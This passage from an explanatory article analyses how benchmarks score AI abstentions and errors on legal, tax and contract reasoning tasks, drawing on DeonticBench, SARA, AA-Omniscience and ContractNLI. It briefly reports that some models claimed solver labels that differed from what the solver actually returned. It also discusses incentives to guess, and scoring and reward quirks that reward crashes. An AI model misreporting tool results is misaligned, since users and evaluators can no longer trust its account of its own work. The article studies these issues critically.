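The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower score under the standard prompt therefore resulted from abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge.

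Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might include the rule that a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. Some exams for people have used this kind of scoring, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. They want established benchmarks to adopt open rubrics because special tests for hallucination get little attention compared with the main leaderboards.

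Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models to see how a scoring rule might affect a developer's decisions. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under the standard prompt, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. Scoring the same outputs with a penalty of 1 per error reversed the result, and GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard even though it prevented many errors.

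With an open rubric, the safeguard improved every model's average score at every penalty tested. (At a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model chose the better of its two answers.) The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

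### Replies to the argument

The proof shows what a test-taker should do to maximise a binary score. It does not show that benchmark scores have shaped real models to that extent, and GPT-5-mini fits that claim poorly. The pressure to guess may be real, but it did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though the newer model abstained on most of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy.

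Causes other than grading may also matter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that never abstaining is the best strategy under binary grading, but argues that grading amplifies a baseline rate of hallucination that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee. It also attributes some hallucination to reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training, when they prefer long and confident text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model that abstains on every question never states a falsehood. The limits therefore rule out a model that answers every question correctly.

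In practice, a better scoring rule may not produce better-judged abstentions. The TruthRL training method gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, TruthRL's coverage barely changed. In preliminary experiments, they also found that TruthRL's advantage over a separate confidence filter came mostly from better answers, since a strong filter identified likely errors about equally well. They tested open-weight models on factual questions and applied the rewards through training, so their results do not contradict Kalai and colleagues' experiment, in which the four models responded to stakes stated in the prompt. Together, the results suggest that it is easier to tell a capable model how cautious to be than to train a given degree of caution into it.

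Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of open rubrics, which is that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A test that left out the penalty could measure whether the model recognises for itself that a mistake about an elevator's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym, rather than whether it can follow a stated penalty. But the benchmark's designers would then have to agree on how bad each mistake is.

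### A benchmark with a penalty

The AA-Omniscience benchmark does deduct points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and each has a short, exact answer. Models must answer from memory, without tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

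A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is partially correct if it is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the answer to one decimal place is 24.8. If *m* is the number of partially correct replies and the other letters keep their meaning, the Omniscience Index is

$$100\times\frac{c-w}{c+m+w+a}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so answering raises the expected index when the chance of being right is above 50%. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a partially correct reply scores 0, like an abstention. The instruction to answer only when confident does not match the 50% threshold exactly. A model that treats "confident" as 90% sure will withhold some answers that would raise its index on average.

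Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

$$\frac{w}{m+w+a}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. In the opening example, 10 of the cautious system's 60 answers are wrong, or 16.7%, but its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. A system that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%.

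In the 2025 results, two models with very different hallucination rates gave answers that were about equally reliable. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got 81% of the remaining 61% wrong, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Leaving partially correct replies aside, 44% of GPT-5's answers were correct, compared with 42% of Haiku's. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it answered far fewer questions.

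If *A* is accuracy and *H* the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the index equals 100 × [*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)], so any two of the three figures determine the third. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its index and accuracy imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong.

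Fable 5.1 had higher end-to-end accuracy than Carbon, but Carbon ranks first on the index because it made fewer errors. The third-highest accuracy on the leaderboard was 66%, and Carbon's was lower, so its index of 54 means that it got at most about 12% of all questions wrong.

The hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to answer many expert-level questions correctly, so it had probably declined nearly all of them.

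The index is harder to exploit, but a model that always abstains scores 0. When the benchmark appeared, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that no real model came close to doing this, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Scores have since risen enough that a model that always abstained would no longer rank near the top.

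### The case for counting abstentions as errors

A model with a negative score on such an index can improve it simply by abstaining at random. Withholding half of its answers by coin toss will, on average, halve both its correct and its incorrect answers, so an index of −10 becomes −5, even though the model is no better at recognising its errors. Abstaining can never raise end-to-end accuracy, and it lowers the score whenever the withheld answer would have been correct.

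End-to-end accuracy therefore gives no reward for skipping hard questions. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, so a score based on errors alone would rank the first higher. But the first is useless to most people, and its end-to-end accuracy is accordingly lower, at 4.95% against 72%. If a correct answer earns one point, the penalty for an error would have to exceed 8.4 points for the first model to score higher. Zhang and colleagues add that the second model might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions where it is most confident, so the first model's higher accuracy does not show that it is better at choosing when to abstain.

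A single number also makes it simple to rank systems on the same questions without having to choose λ, which depends on how much a mistake would harm a particular user. Abstaining is also never the ideal response on SARA, because every question there is answerable.

Scoring abstentions as errors is simple, but it gives a wrong amount and a missing amount the same score. That is accurate for someone who is no worse off with a wrong answer than with none, for instance because they can check any answer at once, but not for a taxpayer who files whatever the system prints.

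### How DeonticBench records an abstention

Dou and colleagues count abstentions as errors, but they also report how many of the errors are abstentions. They replace each abstention with an answer that is meant to be wrong. This answer is −1 dollar for tax amounts and baggage fees, and the opposite of the correct answer for yes-or-no questions. For example, if an appeal was accepted and the program crashed, the scorer records "dismissed".

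The yes-or-no questions have a score called macro-F1. For one class, such as accepted appeals, let *TP* be the number of accepted appeals that the system labels accepted (true positives), *FP* the number of dismissed appeals that it labels accepted (false positives), and *FN* the number of accepted appeals that it labels dismissed (false negatives). The F1 score for the class is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

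Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, usually multiplied by 100. If half the appeals were accepted, a system that labels every appeal "accepted" has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of 33.3, because its F1 for dismissed appeals is zero.

The benchmark's hard set of immigration appeals has 28 cases, 14 accepted and 14 dismissed. Suppose a system answers 14 of them, seven from each class, and gets six right in each. It abstains on the other 14, again seven from each class. With the abstentions recorded as the opposite class, the scorer sees this:

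| | Recorded as accepted | Recorded as dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Really accepted | 6 | 8 |
| Really dismissed | 8 | 6 |

For either class, F1 is 12/(12 + 8 + 8), or 0.429, where each 8 is one incorrect answer plus seven abstentions. Macro-F1 is therefore 42.9, while selective accuracy is 12/14, or 85.7%. A reader who sees only the macro-F1 would conclude that the system is worse than a coin flip, which gets 50% of balanced cases right on average.

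If the system tossed a coin on each of the 14 cases it could not decide, it would get seven more right on average, raising its expected accuracy from 42.9% to 19/28, or about 68%. A developer could get the same gain with a fixed answer. Suppose all 14 abstentions came from calls to undefined rules, and the routine that catches such calls printed "Dismissed" instead of an error message. The seven appeals that were dismissed would then count as correct, and macro-F1 would rise to 65.7, although the system would be no better at applying immigration law. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to guess, but here it acts on the person who designs the system.

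Recording each abstention as the opposite class lowers the F1 of both classes. A crash on an accepted appeal counts as both a missed acceptance and a false dismissal. If the scorer recorded a third label, "no answer", the crash would count only as a missed acceptance, and macro-F1 in the example would be 57.1. Accuracy would be 42.9% either way.

The benchmark's macro-F1 score also depends on which appeals the system abstains on, so two systems with equal counts of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions can score differently. Suppose the system abstained on all 14 accepted appeals and answered all 14 dismissed ones, again with 12 correct. Coverage, selective accuracy and end-to-end accuracy would stay the same, but macro-F1 would drop from 42.9 to 30.

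The stand-in for amounts has a different problem. Dou and colleagues accept an amount *y* for a correct amount *ŷ* if

$$|\operatorname{round}(y)-\operatorname{int}(\hat{y})|\le 1$$

where "round" gives the nearest whole number and "int" drops any cents. If the taxpayer owes nothing, *ŷ* is 0. An abstention recorded as −1 is then exactly one dollar away, which is within the tolerance, so the formula counts it as correct. Since the correct answer is $0 for five of SARA's 100 amount questions, a system that never produced a usable answer would score 5% under the printed formula.

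The released scoring code avoids this problem if it sets abstentions aside before applying the tolerance. Anyone who reuses the code should test it with an abstention on a $0 case. The effect on published scores can only be small, but it favours systems that abstain often, and program synthesis abstains more than direct answering on this benchmark. Recording an abstention as a missing value or as −$1,000 would remove the problem.

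### A training reward that prefers a crash

Dou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write better Prolog, using a reward that ranks the outcomes differently from their evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote five programs for each question, and the solver ran each one for up to 20 seconds. A program scored 1 if its output matched the reference exactly. Wrong results, timeouts and replies without a program scored 0. A program that could not run because of an error scored up to 0.2.

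That partial reward depended on how closely the program resembled the reference program. The scorer listed each program's rules and facts by name and number of arguments. It then divided the number of entries the two lists shared by the number of distinct entries across both, and multiplied the result by 0.2. If each list has ten entries and they share eight, there are 12 distinct entries, and the reward is 8/12 × 0.2, or about 0.13.

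The partial credit was meant to reward the model for choosing the right concepts even when the code failed. But a program that runs and gives a wrong amount gets none, even if it shares every name with the reference. A program with a probability *p* of printing the right amount earns *p* on average, so a crash worth 0.13 is better whenever *p* is below 0.13.

This matters most on hard questions, because the training method compares each program's reward with the average for its group of five. Suppose four programs run and print wrong amounts, and the fifth crashes and earns 0.13. The average is about 0.03, so the crashed program is above average, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like it. If one of the four printed the right amount instead, the average would be about 0.23, and training would discourage the crash, though less strongly than the wrong amounts.

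The training reward ranks a crash above a wrong amount, which happens to match a taxpayer's preference better than the evaluation does. However, the reward does not take the model's uncertainty into account. A model that replied "I don't know" instead of writing a program would receive 0, the same as for a wrong amount, while a broken program with the right names in it would receive more than either.

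## How the split differs between direct answers and programs

Jurayj and colleagues gave nine models SARA's 100 amount questions twice, asking once for direct answers and once for Prolog programs. The models had one attempt each time, and each program had to include both the relevant rules and the facts.

Eight of the nine models form four pairs, each with a chat model tuned for ordinary requests and a reasoning model trained to write out long chains of working before it answers. Three of the chat models are Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), and their reasoning partners all come from the DeepSeek-R1 project. The fourth pair is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. OpenAI has not documented that they share a base model, but they launched close together at identical prices. The ninth model, GPT-5, has no partner.

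The table lists correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions out of 100, in that order.

| Model | Direct answers | Programs | Selective accuracy, direct | Selective accuracy, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 56% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 76% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 74% | 79.2% |
| R1-70b | 43 / 57 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 97 | 43% | 66.7% |
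| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 48% | 55.7% |
| R1-32b | 38 / 62 / 0 | 1 / 2 / 97 | 38% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 22% | 20.4% |
| Qwen-32b | 13 / 87 / 0 | 2 / 17 / 81 | 13% | 10.5% |
| Llama-70b | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 43 / 56 | 9% | 2.3% |

None of the models abstained when answering directly, so their selective accuracy equals their end-to-end accuracy. With programs, they left between 10 and 97 questions unanswered. All nine gave fewer wrong amounts this way, but eight also gave fewer right ones.

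The exception is o3. Its programs produced 19 more correct amounts than its direct answers did, so they must have solved at least 19 questions that it got wrong when answering directly. Since abstaining cannot correct a wrong answer, most of o3's gain came from leaving the inference and arithmetic to the solver.

GPT-5's selective accuracy also rose, from 76% to 80.3%, but this gain is less impressive. Deleting 34 of its direct answers at random would have left, on average, about 50 right and 16 wrong, which is close to the 53 right and 13 wrong that its programs produced. GPT-5 gave 23 fewer correct answers when it wrote programs, and the answers it did give were hardly more reliable.

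The smaller gains may also be due to chance. GPT-5 gained 4 points, DeepSeek-R1 5 and GPT-4.1 8, but their margins of error are about 13, 14 and 15 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. Only o3's gain of 27 points is clearly larger than its margin of about 12. The 66.7% for R1-70b is based on three answers, too few to tell us much.

For four of the weaker models, selective accuracy was lower with programs than with direct answers. Llama-70b abstained on 56 questions. Its programs ran on the other 44 but returned the right amount only once, so a successful run was not a good reason to trust the answer. Deleting 56 of its direct answers at random would have left about four right ones.

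A failed program also does not imply that the question was too hard for the model. R1-70b got 43 amounts right when answering directly, but only three of its programs produced an amount. At least 40 of its 97 abstentions were therefore on questions it had answered correctly in the other test. Writing a complete program seems to require a larger model than applying the statutes in prose. The four models with 32 or 70 billion parameters solved one or two cases each with programs, while the five larger models solved at least 11 each.

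### When the statutes are already in Prolog

In these tests the models had to translate pages of tax law as well as the facts of the case. Jurayj and colleagues then had the solver load SARA's hand-written Prolog version of the statutes, so the model had to translate only the facts. It had to record them under the names that this version gives to its 61 types of event, because a fact recorded under any other name has no effect on the result.

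To show the models the expected form, each prompt included five solved cases with their Prolog translations. A small reasoning model, o4-mini, had picked them by ranking the other 99 cases by how closely their logical structure resembled the case at hand. Jurayj and colleagues call this setting few-shot, the usual term for a prompt with worked examples. Again the models had one attempt:

| Model | Correct / incorrect / abstained | Abstentions, before and after | Selective accuracy, before and after |
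|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87 / 8 / 5 | 30 → 5 | 55.7% → 91.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86 / 9 / 5 | 34 → 5 | 80.3% → 90.5% |
| o3 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 10 → 6 | 83.3% → 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 / 18 / 4 | 46 → 4 | 20.4% → 81.3% |
| Llama-70b | 70 / 27 / 3 | 56 → 3 | 2.3% → 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 / 16 / 44 | 52 → 44 | 79.2% → 71.4% |
| R1-32b | 47 / 33 / 20 | 97 → 20 | 33.3% → 58.8% |
| Qwen-32b | 42 / 38 / 20 | 81 → 20 | 10.5% → 52.5% |
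| R1-70b | 29 / 57 / 14 | 97 → 14 | 66.7% → 33.7% |

Every model abstained less, and seven of the nine also became more accurate on the questions they answered. Coverage and selective accuracy can therefore both rise when the task gets easier. Llama-70b went from one correct program to 70, although it had produced only nine correct amounts when answering directly.

R1-70b started from almost the same position, with two correct programs, but most of its additional answers were wrong. It abstained on 83 fewer questions and gave 27 more correct answers and 56 more incorrect ones. A developer who tracked only how many programs ran would have seen similar progress in both models.

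Chat models mostly did better than their reasoning partners at this narrower task. GPT-4.1 beat o3 by 87 correct answers to 81, DeepSeek-V3 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 78 to 40, and Llama-70b beat R1-70b by 70 to 29. Jurayj and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent, but in the smallest pair the reasoning model R1-32b beat Qwen-32b by 47 to 42. They suggest that training for reasoning may teach a model to imitate the steps Prolog would carry out, when the task is only to copy the form of the examples, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

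Jurayj and colleagues point out that these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because someone first had to translate the statutes and a set of cases by hand. The direct prompts also contained no solved cases, so GPT-4.1's rise from 48 correct answers to 87 combines the effects of the examples, the translated statutes and the solver.

### Newer models and altered tax rules

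Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the comparison with 12 models, most of them newer. They too used the hand-written statutes and had the models translate only the facts, but they also tested SARA's yes-or-no questions. These five models are typical:

| Model | Amounts, direct | Amounts, programs | Yes-or-no, direct | Yes-or-no, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
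| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 87.5% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 83.3% | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 81.3% | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 82.0% |

All 12 models were more accurate with programs when the question asked for an amount and with direct answers when it was yes-or-no. The figures are end-to-end accuracies and don't count abstentions separately. GPT-4o's programs failed to give the right amount on about 18% of the questions, but these failures could be crashes, wrong amounts or a mixture of both.

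The gap on yes-or-no questions comes mostly from those without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. Gemini 3 Pro got 92% of these right directly and 80% with programs. When the claim involved an amount of tax, it scored 99% directly and 98% with programs. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute the advantage of direct answers to the simpler reasoning these questions need.

Prolog's handling of missing facts may also contribute. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If a model omits the fact that a child lived with the taxpayer, the query about the dependent fails and the program outputs "no". The omission causes a wrong answer where a person might have noticed that something was missing, so it raises *w* and leaves *a* unchanged.

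SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its cases and answers in training. To estimate how much the models remember, Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked them to pick out the original version of a case from a list that also included reworded versions. After correcting for chance and for the models' preference for certain positions in the list, they estimated contamination at 90.5% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% to 29% for GPT-4o.

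They then changed the numbers in both the statutes and the cases and recalculated the answers, so that remembering the original amounts would no longer help. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy on amounts fell by 8.7 points for direct answers and 3.2 points for programs. SARA's original questions therefore seem to favor direct answering slightly. But results varied a good deal between models. GPT-5's programs gained 6 points, while o4-mini lost about 15 points with either method.

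*Reasoners or Translators?* includes a potentially misleading column in its summary of Jurayj and colleagues' results. The column is labelled as using the hand-written rules and lists 38 correct answers and 1 incorrect one for GPT-4.1, but those counts come from a stricter test that accepted an amount only when two differently produced programs agreed on it. With the hand-written rules and a single attempt, GPT-4.1 got 87 right and 8 wrong.

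Direct answering has also improved since these experiments. The three models that Xiao and Cai tested in 2026 got more than 90% of SARA's amounts right when answering directly, although LegalBench's scorer accepts amounts within about 10% of the correct one. The counts above are better evidence of how the two routes fail than of how often current models fail.

### Four kinds of rules

SARA covers one area of law. Dou and colleagues built DeonticBench to compare direct answers and programs in four areas. It contains 376 questions on federal tax, 300 on airline baggage fees, 242 on immigration appeals and 5,314 on state housing law. The tax and baggage questions come with long rules that stay the same from case to case, while each immigration or housing question has its own shorter extract.

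In one baggage question, Linda is flying business class from Charlotte to Phoenix on a $186 ticket with four bags to check. Two bags are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200, and large or heavy bags carry surcharges. Linda can choose which two count as free. The reference program tries every pair and keeps the lowest total, $1,166. Leaving her 54-pound bag out of the free pair would cost $70 more. A program can check all six pairs with a few lines of code, whereas a model answering directly has to identify the choice and then work through it.

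Dou and colleagues tested direct answering and two settings for programs. In both, the model writes a complete Prolog program, with no examples in the zero-shot setting and one or two worked programs as examples in the few-shot setting. This few-shot setting is harder than the one in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment because the model still has to translate the rules itself.

They report scores on a hard subset of 28 to 80 questions per domain, with three or four outputs per question. The table gives the direct, zero-shot and few-shot scores in that order. The scores are accuracy in per cent for tax amounts and baggage fees, and macro-F1 for the yes-or-no questions.

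| Model | Tax amounts | Baggage fees | Tax, yes-or-no | Immigration | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8 / 6.7 / 23.7 | 6.7 / 1.7 / 41.5 | 30.3 / 40.5 / 39.1 | 50.9 / 55.5 / 53.0 | 20.2 / 44.7 / 46.6 |
| o3 | 33.5 / 44.4 / 15.2 | 37.8 / 18.5 / 90.8 | 59.5 / 32.3 / 29.5 | 52.6 / 48.5 / 49.4 | 20.8 / 39.6 / 43.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 / 44.0 / 33.1 | 28.4 / 40.2 / 52.3 | 54.0 / 20.2 / 28.7 | 71.5 / 65.9 / 61.4 | 18.4 / 41.2 / 46.8 |
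| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 / 21.9 / 21.6 | 6.2 / 5.7 / 85.8 | 70.0 / 43.9 / 28.7 | 7.2 / 63.0 / 63.1 | 32.1 / 45.0 / 42.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.1 / 8.7 / 0.7 | 12.8 / 4.6 / 22.9 | 66.5 / 27.2 / 37.8 | 53.1 / 35.8 / 24.4 | 25.7 / 43.5 / 38.6 |

No setting is best for every task and model. On baggage fees, all eight general-purpose models did best when shown worked programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from about 6% to 86%. This is probably because an airline's fee rules are the same for every passenger, so a worked program already contains much of the code for the next case. A worked tax program helps less because it encodes only the sections that its own case needs. For example, the reference program for Alice's case has tax brackets for a surviving spouse but none for a single person. On tax amounts, worked programs helped GPT-4.1 but cut o3's accuracy from 44.4% to 15.2%.

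Direct answers scored higher than programs on the yes-or-no tax questions for seven of the eight models. This agrees with Kordjamshidi and colleagues' results, even though the models here had to translate the statutes themselves. Specialising in code did not reliably help. GPT-5.2-Codex reached 95.5% on baggage fees with worked programs, but Qwen3-Coder-Next, also a coding model, got no tax amount or baggage fee right with a program in either setting.

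A few scores are so low that something other than bad reasoning may be responsible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 when answering immigration appeals directly, although always giving the same verdict would have scored 33.3. The scorer replaces each abstention with the wrong verdict, so the score may be low because the scorer could not parse most of the replies. On housing law, all eight models scored below 33 when answering directly, worse than coin tosses would score on average. Unparsable replies could also explain those scores, as could reference answers that a careful reader would dispute.

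### More abstentions, fewer wrong answers

Dou and colleagues also split the outputs into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Models abstained more often when they wrote programs and gave wrong answers more often when they answered directly. Dou and colleagues call this a trade-off between coverage and reliability.

The pattern matches the SARA counts, but "reliability" may be too strong a word for it. A system can give fewer wrong answers out of all questions and still have lower selective accuracy, as Llama-70b did when its wrong amounts fell from 91 to 43. Showing a gain in reliability would require the selective accuracy for each model and setting.

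Most of the errors on DeonticBench were incorrect answers, whether the models answered directly or wrote programs. Many programs ran successfully but printed the wrong result. On their project page, Dou and colleagues call these "confident wrong answers", although the scoring measures only whether an output is usable, not how sure the model was.

In Jurayj and colleagues' first experiment, where models had to translate the statutes themselves, seven of the nine models abstained more often than they gave a wrong amount. With hand-written statutes, eight of the nine gave wrong amounts more often than they abstained. As models get better at producing code that runs, a larger share of their failures comes from misread rules or facts rather than crashes. The solver then protects users less, because it stops only programs that it cannot run.

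### A test set chosen by failed programs

The way Dou and colleagues chose the hard questions affects what the scores can show. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every question. If at least one of the six programs failed, the question became a candidate. People then removed the noisy and ambiguous candidates, and some of the rest became the hard subset. The selection did not use the models' direct answers.

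Selecting questions on which programs failed biases the comparison against programs. Suppose a model's programs fail on 20 of 100 questions and its direct answers fail on a different 20. Both methods are 80% accurate overall, but on the 20 questions where the programs failed, the programs score 0% and the direct answers 100%. The real bias is in the same direction but weaker, because a question needs only one failure in six attempts to qualify, and because the scores come from new outputs and partly from other models.

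Programs may therefore do better on ordinary questions than their scores on the hard subset suggest. When direct answers win, the way the subset was selected could account for some or all of the gap. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.2% on tax amounts with direct answers and 21.9% with programs. Wins for programs are more convincing because they occur despite the selection. On tax amounts, o3's programs beat its direct answers by 44.4% to 33.5%, and GPT-5.1's by 44.0% to 15.9%.

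The full benchmark is biased in the opposite direction. Dou and colleagues used o3 to write the reference programs and gave it a second try if the first program failed. They discarded any question for which neither program ran cleanly and matched the reference answer, so every remaining question is one that a model could solve in Prolog. A comparison on the full set would therefore favour programs, at least in the domains where they discarded many questions.

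The small subsets add further uncertainty. With only 35 hard questions on tax amounts, the 95% interval for o3's 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%. Its direct score of 33.5% has an interval from 20% to 49%, so the two intervals overlap widely.

A follow-up study casts doubt on GPT-5.1's large gap as well. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) retested the model on the hard tax amounts and report a direct accuracy of 54.3%, compared with 15.9% in DeonticBench. The higher score is more surprising because they set the model's reasoning effort to none. If 54.3% is right, GPT-5.1's direct answers score higher than its programs, and a 38-point difference between setups can easily change which route looks better.

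*DAR* mainly tests an approach between direct answering and program synthesis. The model can search a file of the statutes with ordinary computer commands and run short Python programs before it states an answer. With the better of two general-purpose setups, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. The smaller open models mostly did worse than when they answered directly. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, although the largest model in the same family rose from 53% to 77%.

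Across all tasks in that setup, 24.9% of the open models' attempts exceeded the 10-minute limit, and another 2.7% produced output that the software could not parse. For the three proprietary models, only 1.7% of attempts timed out and none produced unparsable output. *DAR* counts all these failures as incorrect, so a reader who sees only the accuracies would mistake many of the open models' missing answers for wrong ones.

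### "Neutral" is an answer

Contracts raise a different problem, because the correct response to a question may be that the text does not settle it. ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements, pairs contract passages (premises) with claims about them (hypotheses). In *Know Your Limits* (not the 2024 survey with the same main title), Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 items by strict logic and added variants to reach 610. They compared five models' judgments with results from Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once.

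In the solver's version, the model translates the premise *P* and the hypothesis *H* into formulas. The label then depends on two checks:

- If *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true, the premise entails the hypothesis.
- If *P* and *H* cannot both be true, the premise contradicts the hypothesis.
- If neither check finds a conflict, the item is neutral.

One premise requires the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. That follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The passage doesn't establish whether it does, so the correct label is neutral.

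The Z3 solver returned "neutral" more often than the models did when they judged the text directly. The published error rates imply that the open model GPT-OSS-120B labeled about 30% of the items neutral, while Z3 labeled at least 59% neutral when working from that model's translations. The true share was 48%. For all five models, Z3 was less likely than the model answering directly to mistake a neutral item for an entailment, and more likely to make the opposite mistake. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of items that were neutral but labeled entailment fell from 12.1% with direct answers to 1.1% with Z3, while the share that were entailments but labeled neutral rose from 9.8% to 21.5%.

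"Neutral" is a usable answer, even though it may look like "I don't know". It means that the passage neither establishes nor rules out the hypothesis, which the scorer can mark right or wrong. A lawyer can also act on it, for instance by asking for the missing definition before the client signs. Counting it as an abstention would remove correct answers from the score and hide cases where the solver was too cautious.

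The study also has real abstentions. When the Z3 code did not run, Wang and colleagues sent the error message back to the model up to three times. If the code still failed, or if the translated premise contradicted itself, they recorded the output as invalid, which leaves the lawyer without an answer about the contract. The share of invalid outputs was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, 15.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

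Removing the invalid outputs gives the solver's selective accuracy:

| Model | Direct judgment | Solver, all items | Solver, usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 59.3% |

As on SARA, the solver made answers more reliable for the model that was best at writing code for it and less reliable for others. The solver's tendency to return "neutral" comes partly from bad translations. If the formulas leave out an assumption that links the premise to the hypothesis, neither check finds a conflict and the result is "neutral" by default. The same kind of omission in a yes-or-no Prolog program produces a "no". Some of the solver's errors are debatable, though, since the two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements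 were about whether an item was an entailment or neutral.

In a further test, the researchers asked the models to translate the text, run the solver and report its label. This gave the highest accuracy for three of the five models, including 83.0% for Claude. But many of the reported labels differed from what Z3 returned when the researchers ran the code. The share of mismatches ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's share falls to 28.6% if its invalid outputs are excluded. A label that a model merely attributes to a solver is a direct answer, so a scorer has to run the code before counting the output as program synthesis.

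### Earlier evidence from grid puzzles

Researchers working on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) had already found that the two routes succeed on different questions. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. A model can write a program that reproduces the examples and run it on the new grid (induction), or it can output the answer grid directly (transduction).

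In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write programs and another to predict answers directly. Both started from the same version of Llama and learned from the same puzzles, so a difference in what they solved could not come from the data or the design. Most puzzles that one model solved were still too hard for the other. Retraining with different random starting points gave much the same split, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Programs did better at counting and at combining several rules, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. This somewhat resembles the results on SARA, where programs did better on amounts and direct answers did better on questions about concepts.

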